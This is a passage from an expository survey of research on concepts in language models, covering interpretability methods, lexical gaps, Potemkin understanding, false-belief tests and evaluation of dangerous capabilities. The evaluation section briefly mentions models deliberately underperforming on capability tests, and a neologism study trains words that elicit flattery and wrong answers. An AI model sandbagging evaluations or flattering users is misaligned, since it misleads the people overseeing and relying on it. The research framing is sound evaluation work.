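The reply is convincing about sorting. If a concept is partly an ability to sort things of one kind, then information that lets someone match half of the stories to the right one of twelve emotions is a large part of what that ability needs. But a table of word vectors doesn't sort anything. Barenholtz did the sorting when he averaged the vectors, built the directions and compared the scores. Similarly, when a researcher uses a probe on a language model's activations, the researcher trains the probe and reads off the answer.

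The reply is weaker on reasoning. "Tree" is associated with both fire and rain, but the association doesn't specify that fire destroys trees and rain keeps them alive. Someone who has the concept can work out what a dry summer will do to a forest. Similarly, 8,000 is an alarming number only to someone who knows what it is a dose of. Richer associations, computed for each context, might eventually cover such cases. But if they let a model predict what will happen to the forest and change its answer when the weather changes, there is little reason to deny that it has the concept.

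## Concepts for which there is no word

When a concept has a name, as desperation and Paris do, researchers can check what they find in a model against that word. This is harder with a lexical gap, where a language has no single word for a concept. English, for example, has no word for sunlight filtering through trees, which Japanese speakers call *komorebi*. A model trained on both languages might have one concept that it can name in Japanese and describe in English, or it might have learned the word and the phrase separately without connecting them.

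### One meaning in several languages

The shared patterns for oppositeness in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest that models represent some meanings independently of any one language. Activation patching provides stronger evidence. Researchers save a model's activations on one prompt, insert them while it processes another, and see how the output changes.

In *Separating tongue from thought*, Clément Dumas and colleagues (2024) inserted a model's activations from one translation prompt into another. Each prompt gave five words with their translations and asked the model to translate a sixth, and the two prompts used different languages and different words. The researchers could change the concept without changing the output language, and the other way round. Both should have changed at once if models stored each meaning together with its language. The researchers also inserted an average of the activations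 for the same concept in several languages, and the models then translated it better. That would be surprising if each language had its own version of the concept, since the average would match none of them.

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a model that carry such meanings. A model's attention is divided among many heads. Researchers already knew of token induction heads, which help a model repeat a text by copying one token at a time. Feucht's team found others that copy a whole word at once, and called them concept induction heads.

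To find these heads, they used words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which the model reads as "w", "ax" and "wing". They gave the model some random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again, up to the second "w". They took a single head's output from just before that "w" and inserted it into a prompt where "waxwing" had not appeared. If this made "ax" more likely after the "w", the head was probably carrying information about more than the next token.

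When the researchers switched off Llama-2-7b's main concept induction heads, the model got worse at translating lists of words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy strings of nonsense. When they switched off its main token induction heads instead, it could translate but not copy nonsense. Asked to repeat an English sentence in this state, it paraphrased, for example writing "many times" for "in many cases".

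They then gave Llama-2-7b two prompts. One asked it to translate the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and the other asked it to translate a different word from Japanese into Chinese. When they inserted the outputs of the concept induction heads from the first prompt into the second, the model wrote the Chinese word for "child". The first prompt contained no Chinese, so those heads must have carried a meaning that the model could express in another language. Another set of heads carried the choice of language. When the researchers copied those heads' outputs from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model translated the German word into English.

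### The place of English

A model's representation of a meaning that several languages share may still be closer to one of those languages. Feucht and colleagues studied models trained mostly on English and expect the models' shared representations to be biased towards it. Chris Wendler and colleagues (2024) had earlier applied the logit lens to Llama-2 models working in other languages, and often found the English word in the middle layers before the correct word in the other language appeared.

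Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested whether such English words affect the answer. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and it answered 大 ("big"). They found activity partway through the computation along directions linked to the English words "big" and "bigger". When they replaced these with the directions linked to "long" and "longer", the model answered 长 ("long").

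The English-linked directions clearly helped to produce the Chinese answer. The model may have worked in English and then translated. Or the directions could stand for meanings that all its languages share, and be easiest to label in English because most of the training text was probably English. Either way, a concept that English doesn't name might be represented less precisely than one it does name. The translation experiments can't test this, because every word in them had an equivalent in the other languages.

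### Finding lexical gaps in a model's vectors

Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026), in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, looked at words without equivalents, using models trained only on Korean and English and a hand-checked collection of emotion adjectives. Of the Korean adjectives, 209 had a single-word English equivalent and 19 did not. Of the English adjectives, 235 had a Korean equivalent and 27 did not, including "lovesick". They didn't count set phrases as equivalents, so their definition of a word is stricter than Zwicky's.

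They put each adjective into the sentence "I am X", or its Korean counterpart, and took the model's vector for the word. For each one, they looked for the closest word in the other language, using this measure of similarity:

similarity(x, y) = 2 cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y)

Here cos(x, y) measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction. The term r(x) is the average cosine between x and its ten nearest words in the other language, and r(y) is the same for y. Subtracting these averages stops a word that is close to nearly everything from counting as a good match.

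If a word has no equivalent in the other language, even its best match there should be poor. Jung's team ran 4,000 tests of this for each language, varying the model, the layer, the processing of the vectors and the words they held out. Words without an equivalent tended to have poorer best matches than the other words in 94% of the tests that started from Korean and 97% of those that started from English.

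Jung and colleagues also trained a classifier on the similarity scores. Its AUC was 0.81 for Korean words and 0.76 for English ones, where 0.5 is guessing. At the threshold they recommend, it found 18 of the 19 Korean gap words and 26 of the 27 English ones. These counts overstate how well the method works, because a classifier that flagged every word would find all the gap words. They report only moderate precision, meaning that many of the flagged words did have an equivalent. Bilingual speakers would still have to check the flagged words, but the method can give them a shorter list.

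The two words it missed were the compound "lovesick" and a Korean adjective that can mean either "enraged" or "in one's glory". Only one of the adjective's meanings lacks an English word, and a single short sentence can't show which meaning is intended.

The result suggests that these models don't treat a word without an equivalent as just another name for the nearest foreign word. But a model may also place a word far from its translation because the word was too rare in its training data for it to learn well. For English, the best single set of vectors came from a model's first layer, where context has had little effect, so Barenholtz's static vectors might do nearly as well.

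### Giving a model a new word

Some concepts may have no name in any language, including concepts a model has formed for its own use. One response is to invent a word. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*.

They first froze the model, so that none of its existing numbers could change. Then they added one new token to its vocabulary and gave it the vector of an unrelated ordinary word as a starting point. Next came 2,100 training examples, made from 700 questions. Each question ended with a request such as "Give me a ~ answer", with the new word in place of the ~. Each came with one answer that showed the concept, such as a single-sentence answer, and one that the model would normally give. Training adjusted only the new word's vector v:

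v = the vector with the lowest average loss(question with the new word, wanted answer, normal answer)

The loss falls as the desired answer becomes more probable, both in absolute terms and relative to the normal answer. The model could read the new word in a prompt but could not generate it. Finally, the researchers asked the model what the word meant, although no training example had described it.

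The method worked well for most of the concepts tested, such as flattery, refusals and wrong answers. Since nothing else in the model had changed, it must already have been able to write such answers, and the new word only brought that ability out. That is close to Fodor's view that people learn words for what they can already represent. His view would get less support if the new word's vector combined several old abilities into a new one, and a vector of a few thousand numbers may be large enough to do that.

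### What "lack" means to a model

When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the word it had learned for single-sentence answers, it included "lack". That seemed wrong, so they tested the word on the original model by adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions. The average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. When asked for a lack answer with a recipe for tiramisu, Gemma ended its reply with "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger model, the median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4.

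Hewitt and colleagues call such a word a machine-only synonym, because it has an effect on models that people wouldn't expect from its meaning. They turned the trial into a general check of a model's self-descriptions, the plug-in test. It replaces the new word with the model's own description of it and measures how much of the effect remains:

score = (result − normal result) / (result in the training examples − normal result)

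A score of 100% means the answers show the concept as strongly as the training examples did. The long descriptions in the table came from a twelve-question questionnaire, which a Gemini model condensed into a single instruction.

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
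| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

On average, the long descriptions did nearly as well as the new words (83% against 92%), so a model can often describe what a new word means to it. The exception is the word for frequent use of "like", whose description captured only a third of the effect.

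Individual synonyms did much worse, and some of them seem to reflect a word's initial vector more than its training. The word for frequent use of "like" began with the vector for "single", and the model's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The word for short answers began with the vector for "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise".

"Lack" also looks less mysterious given that "text" had a similar effect. On the same scale, asking for a "lack" answer achieved about 65% of the change to single-sentence answers, and asking for a "text" answer achieved 60%. Gemma may write less when it gets an odd request, though asking for a "record" answer had no effect. The plug-in test can also fail a good synonym. "Lengthy" accurately describes long answers, but it achieved only 13% of the change. The test measures how a word affects a model's output, which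 isn't always the same as what the word means to the model.

Nearly all these concepts have ordinary English names, so they mostly test the method. One concept that came closer to having no name was that of answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. English can state that rule, but it has no word for whatever such answers have in common. The researchers trained a new word for them, and with it Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead.

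### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. It trained without human games or words, so any concepts it has can't have come from language. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people could learn.

Researchers searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that could represent concepts. They kept a candidate only if another program could learn it from example positions and it contained something that human games did not. The remaining directions had no names, but each came with chess positions that illustrated it.

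Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve some of these positions. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts, and all four did better than before. Only four players took part, some of the improvement could be due to practice with this kind of puzzle, and the players may have learned a rule of thumb that leads to the same moves as AlphaZero's concept. But the teaching relied on examples, and nobody had to name a concept to find or teach it.

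### The Jacobian lens

A language model, unlike AlphaZero, has to turn its work into tokens. The Jacobian lens, a method Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026, makes use of this. For each token in the vocabulary, it finds the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later in the text.

The method starts by asking how a small change in the activations at one layer and position would alter the activations after the last layer, at that position and all later ones. The answer is a large table of numbers called a Jacobian. Any one text gives a table that depends on what the model happens to be doing there, so the researchers averaged the tables over many positions in 1,000 passages:

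J = average of ∂(final activations, here or later) / ∂(activations at this layer, here)

The average reflects what an activation usually disposes the model to say, whatever the text. To read a vector of activations h, they compute:

probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here norm rescales the vector, W converts it to token scores as the model usually does, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Without J, the formula would be the logit lens. The correction from J matters most in earlier layers, where the logit lens works badly.

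The J-space is the team's name for the part of the activations that a small number of these directions can account for. In the middle layers, about 25 of the directions are typically active at once. Together they never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions would.

That small part strongly influences some answers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that when the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space, the model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language, Asia as the continent and the yuan as the currency. But such replacements often failed. In a larger set with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 produced the expected answer, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength of the replacements. They worked best for countries and poorly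 for number words.

The researchers also tested whether the rest of the activations could serve the same function. They took prompts that required an unspoken intermediate step, such as working out which animal spins webs before giving its number of legs. They found the direction for the intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held only about 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it for the same part of another concept's direction changed the answer in 61% of the prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also held the J-space part fixed.

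### What a model can do without its J-space

To see what depends on the J-space, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, over a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to produce.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently. Even with the heaviest blocking, it classified sentiment, judged whether sentences were grammatical, answered multiple-choice questions and found answers in a passage about as well as before. But its accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell almost to zero, and it became worse at translation, summaries and sonnets than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Its performance on maths problems dropped much less when it could write out its steps, perhaps because the text then held the intermediate results, as tally marks can for a person.

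A model may also need the J-space to leave a word out. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe an experiment based on one of their suggestions. Claude read a passage that implied France without naming it, and had to name either that country or a different one. When the researchers removed the direction for "France" from the earlier layers of the J-space, Claude could still name France when asked, but it failed to avoid France about five times as often. Claude apparently had to have the concept active in order to avoid the word.

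Other information affects what a model writes without appearing in the lens. When Claude continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it keeps track of the number of characters so that it can break the line in the right place. The researchers found no number words in the lens while it did this. When they asked how long the line was, numbers appeared at twenty positions in the same passage, and Claude answered "46". So even when a concept has a name, as line length does, its absence from the lens doesn't show that the model isn't using it.

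### Concepts longer than one token

Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens handles words of several tokens badly. When a question required Claude to think of photosynthesis, the lens's closest output was "phot". On questions where the name of the unspoken concept was one to four tokens long, the lens's success rate fell sharply as the number of tokens increased. A reader who knows what to expect can complete "phot", but a fragment such as "un" could belong to hundreds of words.

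Gurnee and colleagues built two extensions to deal with this. For the first, the template lens, they listed about 12,700 common words. Claude wrote short passages for each one that led up to the word and stopped just before it. They averaged the activations at the ends of these passages and computed a direction for each word w:

direction for w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (average for w − average for all words)

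Σ describes how the activations vary together across the passages, and the small term λI keeps the calculation stable. The formula gives more weight to differences that stand out from ordinary variation. This lens worked about equally well for words of any length. The researchers could also use it to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven, and the model then gave the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* as German. The Jacobian lens couldn't make this swap because it has directions only for pieces of the names.

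However, the template lens sometimes gave the final answer instead of the intermediate step. It also needs a list of words in advance, and passages in which each word would come next. Nobody can write such passages for a concept that has no name.

The second extension, the oracle lens, needs no list. It uses another model, trained to propose short phrases that together reproduce as much of the activations as possible. On Claude Haiku 4.5, these phrases accounted for an average of 31% of the variance, after a rescaling that makes this figure hard to compare with the 10% above. Natural language autoencoders also describe activations in free text, but are more likely to include made-up details. With either tool, a concept that has no word can still appear if a phrase describes it, so a missing word is much less of a problem than for the original lens.

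### When the reading is a list of words

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory behind the work, welcomed it. According to that theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once through a shared workspace. They think the J-space resembles such a workspace in many ways, but they stress that Claude has no body, no lasting memory of events and little of the self-sustaining activity found in brains. Gurnee's team takes no position on whether Claude has experiences.

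People can hold perhaps three or four things in mind, so 25 active concepts seems like a lot. In their commentary, Dehaene and Naccache suspect that the figure is too high because the lens outputs tokens, and several tokens can describe parts of one idea. Later tests supported this. When Claude read a list of animals, the lens showed many animal words, including some that hadn't appeared yet. When it read unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across all the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer. A list of 25 words may therefore represent only one or two ideas.

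A list also leaves out how the ideas are connected. For the earlier example, it could include "tenant", "landlord" and "begged" without showing who begged whom.

A more basic difficulty is that the lens can find only what the model is disposed to put into words. The researchers suggest that models may tend to use such representations because all their output is words. That may be right, but their experiments can't establish it, since they chose concepts that have names and looked for them with a tool built from words. They accept that the true workspace may be larger than the J-space. In some layers, certain sparse autoencoder features affected the next layer even more strongly than the lens's directions did, which suggests that the lens captures the workspace only approximately.

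Most of the sparse autoencoder's features were not aligned with the J-space, and these mainly represented syntax and other routine bookkeeping. This suggests that the 90% outside the J-space is not full of unspoken ideas. But people label the features, and they may not recognise a concept they don't have themselves.

At some positions, the top words in the lens make no sense to the researchers. They don't know whether these words are noise, reflect a concept without a single-token name, or mean something they have failed to recognise. If a language model had a concept like one of AlphaZero's, useful to it but absent from human writing, the lens would probably show a list of loosely related or meaningless words. A reader would be likely to dismiss the list, even if the concept affected the model's answers. To find such a concept, researchers would probably have to work as Schut's team did,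 by first looking for a direction, then collecting examples of it and testing whether another learner could pick it up from them.

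## What right words and wrong answers show in capability tests

Most people who judge what a language model can do mark its answers to questions and never look at its activations. This can overestimate or underestimate what the model knows, because it may correctly define something it can't recognise, or fail a question about something it knows well.

### Competence and performance

Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone can do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A student can pass an exam by cheating, or know the subject and still fail because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define the two terms to fit machines too. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

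Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers apply this distinction to language models almost entirely in one direction. Researchers check whether a model that does well memorised the answers or found a shortcut, but when a model does badly, they tend to conclude that it lacks the ability. Millière and Rathkopf suspect this comes from a reasonable wish not to treat models as human, but they think it creates the opposite bias. They give good examples of researchers wrongly concluding that a model lacks an ability, but they don't count how often researchers make this mistake or the opposite one, so the imbalance is an impression.

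Some models fail because the test requires something besides the ability it is meant to measure. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback that the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better.

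Other failures come from too little computation. Many models solve more problems when they can write out intermediate steps. An experimental model by Jonas Geiping and colleagues lets researchers choose how many times it repeats its internal processing before it writes anything. One test sentence is about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and had to buy larger jars because the ___ were too big. The same model ranked "jars" higher with few repetitions and "glow sticks" higher with more.

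A model can also learn a sound method and still give wrong answers because something else it learned interferes. Neel Nanda and colleagues found this in a small network that learned a kind of clock arithmetic. The network had already formed a general method but still got new problems wrong, because answers it had memorised earlier interfered until further training removed them.

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against dismissing a success because the model's method differs from a person's. A model with a general method for addition would be competent at it, however strange the method, whereas a model that looked up sums in a huge memorised table would not, because it would fail on any sum missing from the table.

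Evaluators often struggle to say which of a test's demands are separate from the ability being tested. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that models matched people on letter puzzles, such as working out what MNO becomes if ABC becomes ABE. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb's team replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models did badly when they couldn't run code. That could excuse the models, but people also have to keep track of positions to solve these puzzles, so doing so is arguably part of the ability. An excuse like this is convincing only if the model succeeds once given what it was missing, because otherwise evaluators could explain away any failure.

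### Right definitions and wrong uses

Teachers often take a correct definition as a sign that a student has understood. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that this works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and their own haiku wrong. If models misunderstand things in other ways, asking them for a definition may not expose the misunderstanding.

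In their framework, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks every relevant text as a valid use of the concept (1) or an invalid one (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only with the correct interpretation. A model has Potemkin understanding if:

f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*

A model has "potemkin understanding" of a concept when it gives all the answers that would convince us that a person had understood it, but still misapplies it elsewhere. The term comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but failed to rhyme when it had to write in that scheme. When asked, it recognised the failure.

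The researchers tested 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as slant rhyme, 9 ideas from game theory such as the zero-sum game, and 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. The seven models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2-VL 72B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, V3 and R1. They defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table gives their errors on concepts they had defined correctly:

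| Task | Wrong, all models | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether an example fits the concept | 27% | 24% | 33% |
| Write an example that meets certain conditions | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Edit an example so that it fits or stops fitting | 40% | 29% | 52% |

The paper's own figure for the first task is 0.55 because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a LessWrong post, objects that this makes the numbers look bigger. But there is a case for doubling. If a model knows some of the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest, half of its guesses will be right by luck, so twice the error rate is the share of questions it guessed. The 0.55 means that the models misjudged just over a quarter of the examples, not most of them.

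The post's better objection is that nobody gave the test to people. Students often memorise a definition without being able to use it, so even in people a correct definition isn't a reliable sign of understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this with a simulation that also required some correct judgements of examples before crediting a model with the keystone set. The models still did only modestly better on ten further questions. However, getting all ten right is a demanding standard, because a model that is right 90% of the time would do so only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

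The writing task also required more than understanding the concept. A model might have to write an example of a literary technique that was about friendship, used dialogue and contained the word "gravity". In game theory, it might have to invent a three-by-three payoff table with a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, those where nobody can gain without someone else losing. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every game theory item of this kind, though they judged ready-made examples well above chance. An economics student could understand Pareto optimality and still need several drafts to build such a table.

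The judging task is therefore the fairest of the three. The models judged about 73% of examples correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They had some ability to sort examples, but much less than their definitions suggested.

### Whether a model agrees with itself

A model could misapply a concept because it has a mistaken but stable idea of it, or because it has no stable idea of it. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had models write an example or a non-example of a concept and later judge what they had written. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, while o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, did so in under 2%. But in a broader automated test, where models wrote and answered new questions about a concept and then marked the answers, o3-mini's marks were wrong or inconsistent with its answers about a third of the time.

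All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and no one seems to have rerun the comparison of defining and applying on newer ones by early December 2026. The closest follow-up is by Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, who tested self-agreement in ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. They corrected the scores for luck:

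score = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Models scored 0.89 on average when they judged their own valid examples and 0.67 when they judged examples they had deliberately made invalid. Part of the difference may come from a tendency to answer yes, which Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge they could not fully separate from consistency.

They also compared these scores with how often the models repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of them, even after allowing for scores on ordinary medical questions. The pattern held between models but not between concepts within a single model, and with ten models it could easily have some other cause. Still, it is a good reason not to treat consistency as a sign that a model has the right concept, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

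The 94% figure for definitions may overstate how well models understand them. According to *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), models notice when a technical term appears in the wrong context, but they don't reliably spot a false definition when the context is right, and they have trouble noticing that something is missing from a definition. A model can write a correct definition mostly from recall, since training text contains so many of them, but it needs some grasp of how the parts fit together to reject one that is nearly correct.

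### Ability that a test hides

Michael Frank, who ran the matching tasks with the Pirahã, has also studied how tests can hide what language models know. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, took the idea from research on children, who often fail tests because they misunderstand a question or can't keep all of it in mind. They gave 13 models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, a more demanding and a less demanding form of each kind of problem.

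The model had to solve number patterns and trick questions, such as how much a coat costs if a chair and the coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The answer is $1.50, but $3 comes to mind first. For both kinds of problem, the model either had to write the answer or only had to give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong options.

The other two comparisons were about language. In the demanding form, the prompt asked which word was likely to come next, or which of two sentences was more grammatical. In the other form, the researchers measured the probabilities the model gave to the word or the sentences. These models were trained to predict text, so this form doesn't require them to understand a question about language.

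Models generally did better on the less demanding forms, and the gap was usually larger for smaller models. This link between gap and model size was statistically clear for number patterns, word prediction and grammar, but not for the trick questions. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B at ten points during training. On number patterns and word prediction, the model showed the ability earlier on the less demanding form. An evaluator who used only written answers might therefore report that an ability appears suddenly at a certain size or stage of training, when the model has only just become able to show it.

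A less demanding test can also make a model look more capable than it is, as happened with the trick questions. Small models gave the correct answer a slightly higher probability than the tempting one, while larger models gave the tempting one a much higher probability. But the small models gave much higher probabilities to odd answers than to either of these. They succeeded because the test left out the answers they would actually have given.

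### A worked example

Researchers also give language models written versions of the false-belief task that the Nicaraguan signers took. Suppose a model reads this: "Ana puts her keys in the drawer and goes out. While she is away, Ben moves them to the basket. Ana comes back and goes to get her keys from the". With invented figures, the most probable next words are:

| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
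| table | 0.30 |
| drawer | 0.24 |
| basket | 0.12 |
| all other words | 0.34 |

If the program picks the most probable word, the model writes "table", perhaps because keys in stories are so often on tables. That is wrong. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) scores such items by comparing only the two places in the story:

log-odds = log₂(p(drawer) / p(basket)) = log₂(0.24 / 0.12) = 1

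A positive score counts as correct here because Ana should look in the drawer. The model ranks the correct place above the other, even though its written answer is wrong.

This doesn't show that the model keeps track of what Ana believes. It might favour the place the story mentions first, or associate keys with drawers. So the evaluator changes the story so that Ana watches Ben move the keys. If the probabilities are now 0.10 for "drawer" and 0.20 for "basket", the score is −1, and the model has responded to what Ana saw. If the score is still 1, the model probably got the first answer right without tracking Ana's belief.

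### What "thinks" does to a false-belief test

In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) used this kind of scoring on 17 open models. They did not compare it with written answers, but they had the right controls. Each of 12 stories came in 16 versions. The character either saw the object move or didn't, and the last sentence said either that the character "thinks" the object is somewhere or that the character "goes to get" it. The other variations balanced the order in which the two places were mentioned, so a model couldn't succeed by always choosing the first or the last.

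The results for four sizes of the model OLMo 2, before any training as an assistant, show how much the wording matters:

| Correct answers | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't see the move, "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| Didn't see the move, "goes to get" | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| Saw the move, "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |
| Saw the move, "goes to get" | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |

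With "thinks" in the sentence, the 13B model also chose the old place in 81% of the stories where the character had watched the object move. An evaluator who used only the first row would miss this and conclude that the model understands false beliefs.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues explain this by how people use the verb. "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" suggests that Bo may not have gone, since a speaker who was sure would say "knows". A model that has learned this will predict a mismatch between belief and reality after "thinks", whatever the character saw. People show a similar but much smaller difference between the two kinds of story. The researchers also computed a direction in OLMo 2 7B from the difference between the "thinks" and "goes to get" versions. Adding it made the model better at "goes to get" stories with a false belief and worse at those with a true one.

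They conclude that the models' success is not robust, and that a model deserves credit only if it succeeds whatever the character knows. That is the right standard for calling a model reliable, but the table also contains evidence of some ability. With "goes to get", the 32B model chose the old place in 83% of the stories where the character hadn't seen the move and in 25% of those where the character had. The word "thinks" can't explain that difference of 58 percentage points. The difference was 44 points in the 13B model and under 5 in the two smaller models. The larger models apparently do respond to what a character saw, but a habit tied to one verb often outweighs that response.

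### Asking for the word

When researchers search a model's answers for a word, the model had no reason to use it in most of them. A reverse-dictionary test instead gives the model a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asks for the word.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, ran this test on Llama 3 70B with descriptions from a large database of everyday objects. Each prompt began with example descriptions and their words. The model gave exactly the expected word 79.5% of the time with one example and 89.5% with 24. The extra examples probably made it clearer what sort of answer the researchers wanted, so a test with only one would have underestimated the model by ten percentage points. They are unlikely to have taught the model the missing words, because they described other objects.

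To check whether the model was only copying from its prompt, the researchers included the test description in the prompt with a wrong label, such as a random string of letters. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong label. As they added correct examples for other objects, it increasingly gave the right word instead. So the model wasn't simply copying, though it could still have remembered some descriptions from dictionaries in its training text. It also did worse when the researchers scrambled a description's word order, which suggests that it used more than the individual words.

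Asking a model to name something from a description makes a missing word much stronger evidence that the model lacks the concept. The odds formula for a missing word depends on how often a model with the concept would fail to produce the word. If such a model would leave out "spleen" in 97% of answers about cooking, one answer without it barely changes an even chance that the model has the concept. If it would produce the word from a description 85% of the time, a single failure lowers that chance to about 13%.

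However, the model still has to produce a word, so it can't pass the test on a concept that has no name. A model trained to withhold "smile" would presumably fail on a description of a smile. Exact matching also counts a good synonym as wrong. A correct name is only one sign of a concept, as the Potemkin results suggest, so evaluators should then ask the model to sort new examples and say what would happen if something changed.

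Xu and colleagues partly did this by using the activations that the descriptions produced. When they used these activations to sort objects into categories such as food and animals, the results matched people's categories about 91% of the time, compared with 78% for static word vectors. In picking the odd one out of three objects, the activations matched people's choices 52% of the time and the static vectors 43%. The ceiling, set by how much people agreed with one another, was about 68%. The activations did worst where people had judged by colour or texture, which text seldom describes in detail.

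### Failing a test of a dangerous capability

Evaluators sometimes test whether a model can do something harmful, and developers may use the model's failure as a reason to release it. Suppose evaluators ask a model once, without giving it any tools, to break into an unfamiliar computer system, and it fails. They can conclude only that it failed under those conditions. Millière and Rathkopf write that both successes and failures "offer only defeasible evidence", meaning that further facts can overturn conclusions drawn from them.

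Failing a test is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when a model with that ability would be unlikely to fail. Evaluators can make such a failure less likely by rewriting unclear instructions, adding worked examples, giving the model tools and letting it reason for longer. They can split the task into parts to see where the model goes wrong. They can also train the model on similar tasks, though quick improvement doesn't prove that the ability was already there, for the same reason that quick relearning doesn't.

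The number of attempts matters too. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, then:

P(no success in n attempts) = (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 61% chance of failing 50 attempts in a row. Someone who makes 200 attempts with the same model has an 87% chance of at least one success. If successes are easy to recognise and failures have few consequences, as when an attacker tries to guess a way past a login page, 50 failures are poor evidence of safety. They are better evidence if one failure would alert the victim.

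Evaluators can also check their own methods. They could take a model that has the ability, train it to withhold that ability as the hint-giving models withheld their words, and give it to colleagues who don't know what it can do. Their report that another model lacks the ability deserves little confidence if they missed it in the trained model, and more if they found it. A model may also underperform deliberately, in which case repeating the same test would not help much.

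Testers' efforts to draw out a capability should match what people who might misuse the model could do. People who can download a model's weights, the numbers set by training, can retrain it. If the developer plans to publish the weights, a failure without retraining is therefore weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability than it would be if people could only chat with it. The result may also go out of date, because someone may later build better tools for the same model.

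For these reasons, "the model cannot do this" is usually too strong. It would be more accurate to report, for example, that the model failed all 50 attempts with certain tools, a certain limit on its reasoning and two weeks of work on the prompts. A developer can then judge whether an attacker is likely to try harder than that.

A passed test can also mislead. A model that correctly answers written questions about breaking into computer systems may still be unable to break into one, just as the models in the Potemkin study often couldn't apply concepts they had defined. But a correct explanation can be dangerous even if the model can't use it, because a person who reads it may be able to act on it.

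## What production models register but do not say

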